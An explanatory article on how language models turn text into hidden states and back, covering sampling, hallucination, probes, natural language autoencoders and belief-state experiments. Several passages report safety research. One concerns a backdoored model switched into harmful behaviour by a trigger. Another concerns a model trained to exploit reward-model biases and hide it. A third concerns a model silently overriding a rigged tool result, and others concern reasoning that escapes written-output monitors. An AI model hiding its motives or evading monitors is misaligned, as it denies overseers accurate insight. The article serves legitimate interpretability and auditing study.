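# How one latent space in a language model yields many continuations, some accurate and some invented

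## From text to vectors and back to text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. To produce a long answer, the program repeatedly picks a fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many of the resulting statements are true, but some are fabrications, meaning false specifics (a birthplace, a date, a citation) stated as if they were known. The research literature usually calls these hallucinations. Readers can't easily tell them from true statements by the wording, because both are written in the same fluent prose.

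Between input and output, the network works only with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Researchers with access to a model can record these vectors, train other programs to read them, and overwrite them while the model is running. Much of the evidence on how true answers and fabrications arise comes from this kind of work.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The text must first be converted to numbers. A fixed procedure splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of set size, and different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for teaching non-experts about model internals, gives the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.

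The model then looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two working parts. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at other positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, set out. For layer ℓ:

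h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have written into it.

The vector h(ℓ) at one position is called a hidden state, or an "activation" in many papers. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of the two fairly small models it uses. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, while Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each. A prompt of eight tokens produces 256 hidden states in the Llama model, or about a million numbers.

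An intermediate layer can give a more useful summary of text than the final layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used hidden states from every layer of several models as summaries of text in 32 tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. They suggest that the final layer can become too specialised for predicting the next token. Readers can check a claim about "the hidden state" only if they know which layer and position it refers to.

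Hidden states are also short-lived. The parameters persist between uses. They are the numbers (about eight billion in Llama-3.1-8B) that are set during training and that every layer uses in its arithmetic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned parameters as implementing algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output. If a model has learned where Barack Obama was born, its parameters hold that knowledge even when nobody is using the model, whereas its hidden states hold it, if at all, only while the model is processing a text about him. Each run uses only the parameters and the input text, so a search result or an uploaded document helps only by becoming part of that text.

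### Scores, probabilities and the draw

At the top of the stack the model has to get from a vector back to a token. It uses an output matrix (the unembedding matrix), which contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final hidden state by this matrix gives each token a score, or logit. The score is high when the hidden state points in much the same direction as that token's own vector. Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

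probability of a token = exp(score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Here T is the temperature, which the user or operator sets; T = 1 leaves the scores unchanged. The program then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". This example considers only three continuations, with made-up scores of 3 for Honolulu, 2 for Chicago and 0 for Portland. It also treats each city as one token, though a real model might need several. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 28.5, gives the probabilities. The other columns use the same scores at other temperatures.

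| Continuation | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Chicago | 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Portland | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

At temperature 1, about one run in four gives Chicago, which is false. Until the draw, everything inside the network, including the hidden states and the scores, is the same in those runs as in the runs that give the correct answer, Honolulu.

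Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doubles the gaps between the scores, which reduces Chicago to about one run in eight. Greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token, would never produce it. But temperature only rescales the scores, whether or not the top-scoring token is correct. If Chicago had scored 3 and Honolulu 2, a lower temperature would make the model wrong more often, and greedy decoding would make it wrong every time.

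### Why the full state is more than one vector

The final hidden state at the last position is enough to determine the probabilities of the next token, but not those of the tokens after it. Once the program appends "Honolulu" and runs the network at the new position, attention in every layer uses the vectors of all earlier positions (and never those of later ones).

Each layer computes three further vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the new position with the keys at every position so far, turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes how this cache grows with every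 token. According to *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), the cached keys and values across all layers form an exact internal state of the model. Given the cache and the incoming token, the model computes the same result as if it had processed the whole text again from the start.

"One latent state" can therefore mean either the final-layer vector at the last position, which determines the probabilities for the next token, or the full set of stored vectors, which, together with the parameters and the next token, determines the probabilities of everything that could follow. Most experiments read or alter single vectors, so their results may not apply to the full set.

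### Two meanings of "latent space"

The space in which hidden states lie has many names. A 2025 essay, *LLMs and Beyond*, lists semantic space, embedding space, representation space and activation space among the near-synonyms of latent space, and adds that "embedding" usually refers to a lasting representation rather than a passing activation. "Latent space" also has another established meaning, from models that generate images, which causes more confusion than the variety of names.

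An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a much smaller vector, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from that vector. The latent space is the space these vectors lie in. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *The Latent Space* that training for accurate reconstruction makes this space relatively smooth: distances in it have perceptual meaning, and points on the line between two encoded images decode to coherent intermediate images.

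Yu and colleagues define a language model's latent space as the family of its hidden-state spaces. Training rewards prediction of the next token and places no explicit constraint on the geometry of these spaces. In a standard transformer, the hidden state keeps the same length from the first layer to the last, so the model has no narrow middle, and no decoder learns to rebuild the prompt from the hidden state. The training objective gives no reason to expect true statements and fabrications to occupy different regions, so experiments would have to show that they do.

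### Recalled or guessed, true or false

A language model may arrive at false answers in different ways. Texts that mention Obama often mention Chicago too, so a model learns to associate the two. Cheang and colleagues argue that a model which wrongly gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace goes through much the same process as one which correctly gives "Honolulu": early layers assemble attributes of the subject, middle layers carry them to the last position, and upper layers read one out. Their example of a false answer without any such association is "Portland" as a completion of "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". The model has no relevant knowledge of this person and gives "Portland" only because the sentence calls for a city name.

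The process behind an answer and the truth of the answer are thus separate matters. Recall means producing an answer by reading out an association about the subject that the model learned in training, whether or not the answer is true. A guess is an answer that rests on no such association. Crossing process with truth gives four cases:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | "Barack Obama was born in the city of Honolulu" | "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" |
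| Guessed | "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden", inferred from the sound of the name | "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland" |

A test that only counts correct answers cannot distinguish a correct guess from recall. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned the author's birthplace, or it may only have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They re-examined 1,209 statements that the model GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier work had treated as cases of recall. They judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts of this kind, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

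They also distinguish heuristics, which are confident answers based on a surface cue, from guesswork, which means answers that change when the question is rephrased. Both belong in the lower row here because neither uses anything the model has learned about the particular person.

The line between the rows is partly a matter of degree. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted a false answer as driven by an association if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, so a different threshold would have reclassified some answers. They did not divide the correct answers, so any lucky guesses are grouped with the recalled facts.

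### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

Researchers use a few tools to find out which process produced an answer. Some only read the hidden states, while others change them and record the effect on the output.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true. High accuracy shows that the property is decodable, meaning that the probe can recover it from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use the property, and that the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with it.

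The logit lens applies the output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which shows the tokens the model would rank highest if the computation stopped there. In a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues, a philosophy student tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found "steward" ranked highly in several places before the final layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The readout is approximate because earlier layers need not store information in the format the output matrix decodes.

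Individual numbers in these vectors are poor units of study because a single neuron tends to respond to several kinds of thing, as Sharkey and colleagues recount. Researchers look instead for features, which are directions in latent space that each respond to one recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder finds many features at once by learning to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Its middle layer is therefore wide, unlike the narrow middle of an image autoencoder. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that training the dictionary once yields millions of features, whereas a probe may need a purpose-built dataset for each concept. However, Barez and colleagues note that two sparse autoencoders with different random starting points can recover substantially different features from the same data.

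Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to Paris, and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to Rome. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the state from the same layer and position in the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to Paris, that state was sufficient to carry the difference between the two answers, and if nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

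Steering adds a vector to a hidden state while the model generates text. One common method takes the average hidden state over examples of a wanted behaviour, subtracts the average over examples of an unwanted one, and scales the difference to the desired strength. If adding the vector consistently changes the output, that is evidence that its direction influences the behaviour, although it may also disturb other features.

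Studies that try to detect fabrications from hidden states mostly report results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that scored above 0.99 at detecting when a hidden trigger had switched a deliberately sabotaged model into harmful behaviour. An AUROC always depends on which cases the testers compared. A detector that reliably separates Portland from Honolulu could have a high AUROC and still be useless for separating Chicago from Honolulu.

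## What a hidden state records, and what gets invented when it is put into words

A probe tests a hidden state for one property, such as whether the statement that produced it is true. Some researchers have instead tried to translate the whole vector back into text. A faithful translation would show how much of the source text the vector retains, but the translating program can also write fluent sentences that have no basis in the source.

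### Turning vectors back into text

The idea predates the current kind of language model. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built autoencoders that compressed and rebuilt sentences instead of images. With a plain autoencoder, the points between encoded sentences mostly did not decode into sensible sentences. Moving in steps from the vector for "i went to the store to buy some groceries" to the vector for "horses are my favorite animal" produced strings such as "horses are to buy any groceries".

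Their remedy was a variational autoencoder, which encodes each sentence as a small cloud of points and penalises clouds that are far from a shared central distribution. The decoder must produce a sensible sentence from any point in a cloud, and neighbouring clouds overlap. Points between two encoded sentences now decoded to new, fluent sentences.

Making every region of the latent space decode to good English also made the decoder less accurate. For example, encoding "we looked out at the setting sun" and decoding from the centre of the region assigned to it produced "they were laughing at the same time". The output is fluent and about the right length, but it has nothing to do with the sunset. Fluency in such a space is therefore no longer a sign that the decoder has recovered the original sentence.

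Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered text far more exactly. They worked with embeddings, the vectors that search software stores to find documents with similar meanings. A model that guessed the text in a single attempt did badly, so their program ran each guess through the embedding model, compared the resulting vector with the target, revised the wording and tried again. This method recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word. It also recovered patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes.

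Re-embedding each guess let the program check it against the target vector. A fluent but wrong guess gives a vector some distance from the target, and the program can measure that distance without access to the original text.

### Different prompts give different hidden states

Embedding models produce one vector per passage for others to search, while a language model uses its hidden states to make its own predictions. There was reason to expect these states to lose information, because some operations in a transformer can turn different inputs into the same output. Normalisation, for instance, discards a vector's length.

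Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a transformer of standard design starts with random parameters, then with probability 1 any two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last position. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. Transformers consist of very smooth operations, so this function is real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. For any two different prompts, some parameters produce different hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting parameters therefore have no chance of giving both prompts the same hidden state, and the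 paper shows that ordinary training does not lead to such parameters either.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Still, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared billions of pairs of hidden states from six language models. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt from the hidden states of one layer. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the computed hidden state matches the recorded one.

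Injectivity means that the hidden states identify the prompt exactly, but it can't show what a trained model does with that information. The theorem applies just as well to a model with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Two prompts that differ by one digit in a date may give hidden states that differ too little, or in too obscure a direction, for any later layer to respond to the difference.

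A tool for reading hidden states can also produce results that the model never computed. Suppose a prompt contains two long numbers. A powerful enough tool could recover the prompt from the hidden state and multiply the numbers itself. The product would then be decodable from the hidden state even if the model had never multiplied them. A simple probe has little capacity to do this, but a language model has a great deal, and recent methods use language models to read hidden states.

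### An autoencoder with words in the middle

One such method is *LatentQA*, which trains a decoder language model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states. Training the decoder requires hidden states paired with correct descriptions, which are hard to obtain because nobody can look up what a hidden state encodes. *LatentQA* therefore generates approximate labels automatically.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, object that this kind of training works only where researchers already have some way of knowing what the hidden state contains. A question can also prompt an invented answer. When they asked a question-answering reader they had trained about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a confident but irrelevant explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

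They developed an alternative at Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs neither labels nor questions. It turns a hidden state into a description and then turns the description back into a hidden state. If the second hidden state is close to the first, the description must have carried much of the information. The method uses three copies of the same language model.

The target is the model under study, and its parameters stay fixed. The researchers run it on a text and take its hidden state at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They scale this vector to length 1.

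The verbaliser is a second copy of the language model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's starting vector with the hidden state, multiplied by a fixed factor. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages, totalling fewer than 500 tokens. The researchers call these passages an explanation.

The reconstructor is a third copy, cut off at the layer the hidden state came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its own hidden state at the last token into an estimate of the original vector.

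The verbaliser never has access to the source text, and the reconstructor never has access to the original hidden state. Whatever passes between them has to pass as words. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the original hidden state, z is an explanation that the verbaliser has sampled for it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. Because L is hard to interpret on its own, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

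fraction of variance explained = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average of all the hidden states. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

### The warm start and the reinforcement learning step

The main training could not begin from plain copies of the target model. A language model has never received a hidden state from its upper layers in place of a token's starting vector, and the untrained verbaliser wrote nonsense. To prepare both copies for this training, the researchers cut off texts at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise each text up to the cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden state from the summary.

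The prompt for these summaries asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the text was cut off, and to list the features most useful for predicting the next words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The summaries' format, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted through the rest of training. When an explanation reads like an account of a model's thoughts, that is partly because training began with summaries written that way.

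After the warm start, the two copies train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and each step adjusts its parameters to bring its estimates closer to the original hidden states. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because it samples its words, and the error can't pass back through that sampling as it would through smooth calculations.

The verbaliser samples a group of explanations for one hidden state, and the reconstructor turns each explanation into a vector. An explanation's reward is higher when the squared error between its vector and the hidden state is lower. The update then makes the explanations with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. The reward depends only on this error, and no one checks the explanations against the source text.

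The reward also doesn't require readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores went up. The warm start and a penalty on how far the verbaliser's word probabilities could drift prevented this. To test whether the readable text still contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

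The warm start alone typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. This fraction rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the one before. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

Even at a score of 0.7, the words leave out much of the hidden state. The squared error is still 30% of what the constant guess would give, so the typical distance from the original vector is about 55% of the constant guess's (the square root of 0.3).

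The explanations became more informative as the scores rose. On five tests where the researchers knew what information the hidden state should contain, NLAs for three Claude models improved over training, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%.

### Invented details

Explanations also contain details that are not in the source. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example from an experiment on how Claude plans rhymes. The prompt was a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, but the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

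The paper calls these errors confabulations. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Opus 4.6 on texts similar to those used in pretraining. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the checkable claims from each explanation and judged how specific each claim was and whether the text supported it. Haiku made some mistakes, but the researchers found it generally reliable.

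Claims about themes were correct more often than claims about details. One of the texts was about Korean historical records. A claim about such a text can be broad, such as that it concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, or more specific, such as that it mentions a figure named Jungjong or contains a particular sentence. The explanation of this text included the false claim that the text referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok".

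Most false claims were like this one, wrong but related to the subject. The Joseon Wangjo Sillok is the official chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, and a writer on Korean historical records could easily have cited it. The mistake resembles giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, where a strong association replaces the particular fact.

It also shows that an explanation can be wrong about a text without being wrong about the world. An explanation is faithful to the input if it matches the text the model was reading. If a prompt says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a faithful explanation would describe a text that places his birth there. An explanation that mentioned Honolulu would be correct about Obama but unfaithful to the prompt. The NLA tests measure only faithfulness. Even an NLA that never invented a detail would leave open whether hidden states distinguish true statements from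 false ones, the question that truth probes address.

Users of an NLA have the source text, so they can check claims about it directly. The researchers also looked for signs of reliability that don't depend on the text, since such signs might help with claims that nobody can check.

Repetition is one sign that a claim is true. When the NLA was run separately at each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims in the final explanation that also appeared in earlier ones were more likely to be true. This would be expected if inventions come partly from the randomness of sampling, because a detail that one draw happens to produce is unlikely to appear in the next. But the ten hidden states come from nearly the same stretch of text, so they are far from independent. If the whole passage strongly suggests the Sillok, the same false claim could appear at several tokens.

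The researchers also used the reconstructor to check individual claims. They deleted one claim from an explanation, ran the reconstructor on the rest, and measured how much the error grew. If a claim describes nothing in the hidden state, deleting it should increase the error very little. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was noisy within individual texts, and the paper concludes that the reconstructor provides only weak evidence about any single claim.

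The rate of false claims was substantial at the start of reinforcement learning and stayed roughly flat, even as the explained variance climbed. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training for better reconstruction should have reduced that rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage invention directly.

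### Why a good reconstruction can contain false claims

The reward is given to the explanation as a whole. If four out of five passages describe the hidden state well and the fifth does not, the explanation can still score higher than the others in its group, and the update then makes all five passages more likely. Over many samples, a useless claim should become no more likely on average, but it will disappear only if it lowers the reward.

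Some false claims barely lower the reward, because two descriptions that lead the reconstructor to nearly the same vector get nearly the same reward. "A text about Joseon records" and "a text about Joseon records that cites the Sillok" may well be such a pair. The false detail may even help, since naming a specific chronicle conveys the period, country, scholarly tone and subject in a few words. If all of those are right, the vector could move closer to the original even though the text never mentions the chronicle. In the deletion test, relevant false claims contributed more than unrelated ones, which fits this account.

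When the researchers rewrote explanations to remove contradictory claims, the explained variance fell substantially. They point out that a drop is expected because the rewrite removes information. But contradictory claims can't all be true of one text, so the result also suggests that some of the material that helped the reconstructor was false.

A claim can also be wrong about the text but accurate about the hidden state. A model that reads about Joseon records may activate its associations with the dynasty's kings and chronicles, because any of them might come up in the next sentence. The hidden state would then contain something about the Sillok, and the verbaliser's error would be to report something the model expected as something the text said. The tests can't distinguish this from invention, because the judge compared claims with the text and had no independent record of what the hidden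 state contained.

### Claims about the model's own thinking

The error rates do not cover what are usually the most interesting parts of an explanation, those that describe what the model is inferring or intending. A researcher can search a text for the name of a chronicle, but has no transcript of the model's thinking to check these descriptions against. Anthropic acknowledges that explanations may also invent details about internal reasoning, which would be harder to catch.

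The researchers found other evidence for such claims in a handful of cases. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote a word in it, and references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

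In another case, researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, also found features for a number ending in 91 that were active while the model was still reading the problem.

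The researchers could also test some claims by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user's request for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The explanations mentioned the reward, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The result is good evidence that the wording captured something that influenced the answer, although the original behaviour was fragile and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

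Agreement of this kind supports the claims it concerns, but it doesn't give an error rate for the others. The cases researchers choose to write up are also unlikely to be a random sample.

Like the reader who multiplied the two numbers, the verbaliser may also work out something that the target never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying weakness of the method. The verbaliser is a full language model, and they cannot tell which part of a hidden state led it to write a given sentence.

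One experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Those researchers had then taught the model to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that auditing agents without access to the training data found this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had an NLA, and in less than 3% with other tools. Some of the NLA's explanations mentioned the Oxford study by name.

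However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the same altered model, so its own parameters also contained knowledge of the study. It could have supplied the name itself after a much vaguer hint in the hidden state. NLAs trained at a later layer of the same model started with the same knowledge but did not mention reward models, so the verbaliser's output must depend at least partly on the hidden state. This comparison doesn't show how much of the detail comes from there.

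In May 2026, Anthropic advised reading explanations for their themes and seeking independent confirmation before fully trusting a finding. It also considered NLAs too computationally intensive for large-scale monitoring during training, since they generate hundreds of tokens for every hidden state.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December newer models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which left less to examine for anyone who monitors only their written output. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says the loss of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states directly.

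## A hidden state as a summary of possible futures

Methods that turn a hidden state back into words are used to find what it retains of the text so far. But a language model is trained to predict the text that follows, and many details of a prompt make no difference to its predictions. A hidden state could therefore drop those details and still support every prediction the model has to make.

### What a summary has to keep

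A belief state is a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting what follows. In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) call a vector a belief state for a partial text if some procedure, given only that vector, can sample complete continuations with the right probabilities. Two pasts can share a belief state if and only if each possible future has the same probability after either one.

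In simple cases, a belief state is a set of probabilities over the hidden causes of a text. Suppose a text is either a reference work or a fairy tale, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. Each word has a fixed probability in each kind of text: "dragon" has 0.01 in the reference work and 0.09 in the fairy tale. If the first word is "dragon", Bayes' rule gives:

P(fairy tale | "dragon") = (0.5 × 0.09) ÷ (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.9

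The probability that the next word is "dragon" also rises, from 0.05 at the start to 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.082. A predictor that ignored the evidence would stay at 0.05 and do worse on average. A good predictor doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule explicitly, but something inside it has to vary with the odds between the two kinds of text.

These odds describe what the source of the text is likely to produce next, not what is true. The most likely next sentence in a fairy tale is often false, so a model with perfect belief states would still write falsehoods wherever the preceding text made them likely.

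### Same next word, different later text

Now suppose that both kinds of text always begin a paragraph with "The" and otherwise choose words as before. At a paragraph break, a reader who gives the fairy tale a probability of 0.9 and a reader who gives it 0.1 both predict "The" with certainty. For the word after that, the first reader gives "dragon" a probability of 0.082 and the second gives it 0.018. A state that held only the next-word probabilities at the break would be the same for both readers, so it could not produce these different predictions.

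A transformer can recover such information later because attention gives it access to earlier positions. Hu and colleagues give the example of a language with two equally likely texts, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a model could compute the same final vector after A as after B and still predict C perfectly. It could then predict the last letter by attending to the first. Perfect next-token prediction therefore does not guarantee that the final vector is a belief state.

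Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a training task that closes this loophole. A small network must predict the model's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token, without access to earlier positions. They prove that if a model succeeds perfectly at both this task and next-token prediction, its final-layer vectors are belief states.

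Taken literally, though, the definition is easy to satisfy. A hidden state almost always identifies its prompt, and a powerful enough procedure could work out the continuations from the prompt. Experiments therefore apply the stricter test of whether something as simple as a linear map can read the belief from the hidden state.

### The Mess3 experiment

To check such a reading, researchers need to know the correct belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, therefore trained small transformers on artificial sources. ("Residual stream" is another name for the sequence of hidden states that the layers add to.)

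The Mess3 process is a hidden Markov model that generates a sequence of the letters A, B and C. It has three modes, one for each letter, and the reader can't observe which mode it is in. At each step, it stays in its current mode with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two with probability 0.05 each. It then outputs the letter of the mode it is now in with probability 0.85, or one of the other two letters with probability 0.075 each.

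A reader who knows these rules can update the probabilities of the modes after every letter. The reader adjusts the probabilities for a possible change of mode, multiplies each one by the probability of the observed letter in that mode, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Letters so far | Mode A | Mode B | Mode C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
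| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one mode. A new letter maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy nearer to that letter's corner. The next letter does the same to that copy, and the beliefs a reader can reach form a fractal. The source's rules determine the fractal's shape, so Shai and colleagues could predict it without examining a model.

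They trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 numbers in each hidden state, to predict the next letter. For each input they recorded the final-layer hidden state a and calculated the correct belief b. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and constant c that brought Wa + c closest to b. When they plotted the values of Wa + c, the points formed the fractal.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce a pattern by chance, so they added controls. A map fitted to 20% of the data had a similar error on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually over training, which rules out the architecture alone as its source. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so that the targets still formed the fractal but no longer matched the texts. The regression then mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

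Mess3 can't show that the model keeps more than its next-letter prediction, because the mode probabilities and the next-letter probabilities determine each other. For example, the probability that the next letter is A is about 0.114 + 0.659 × the probability of mode A. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help a reader predict the second, but the reader needs it to predict the third.

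In the model trained on this source, distances between the represented beliefs closely followed distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.95. For distances between next-bit predictions, R² was only 0.31. However, the regression could recover these beliefs only from all layers together, not from any single layer, including the last, which only has to supply the next token.

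Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs could be decoded, but did not test how the model computed them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues examined transformers trained on similar sources (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025). They found that attention performs a partial form of Bayesian updating, adapted to processing many positions in parallel.

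### Do the toy results carry over to natural text?

The sources in these experiments have at most five modes and three letters. Natural text has so many possible causes that, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge, a full table of their probabilities would not fit in a hidden state. A model might avoid the full table by tracking independent factors separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested this in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), using five artificial sources running at once. Each source takes two numbers to track, so tracking them separately takes 10 dimensions, while a joint table over all combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. About 10 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the trained model's hidden states, whereas a joint table would have needed 135. Tracking factors separately makes large belief states more feasible, but the data were still synthetic.

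Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to ordinary prose. Google's model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each new token the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea knew these rules and could run the steered model, and so could calculate what an ideal reader would believe about the active direction at every token.

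A new model with 110 million parameters was then trained on the documents alone. A linear probe recovered the ideal reader's beliefs from the model's hidden states with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top-ranked direction was the active one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal reader and 12.5% for chance.

Much of this success had little to do with the ring. In a comparison model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, the probe still reached an R² of 0.41. A model can reach that score by recognising which direction the recent words suggest. The first model's extra 0.08 is the evidence that it also learned which changes were likely. As expected, this advantage disappeared before the first change in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

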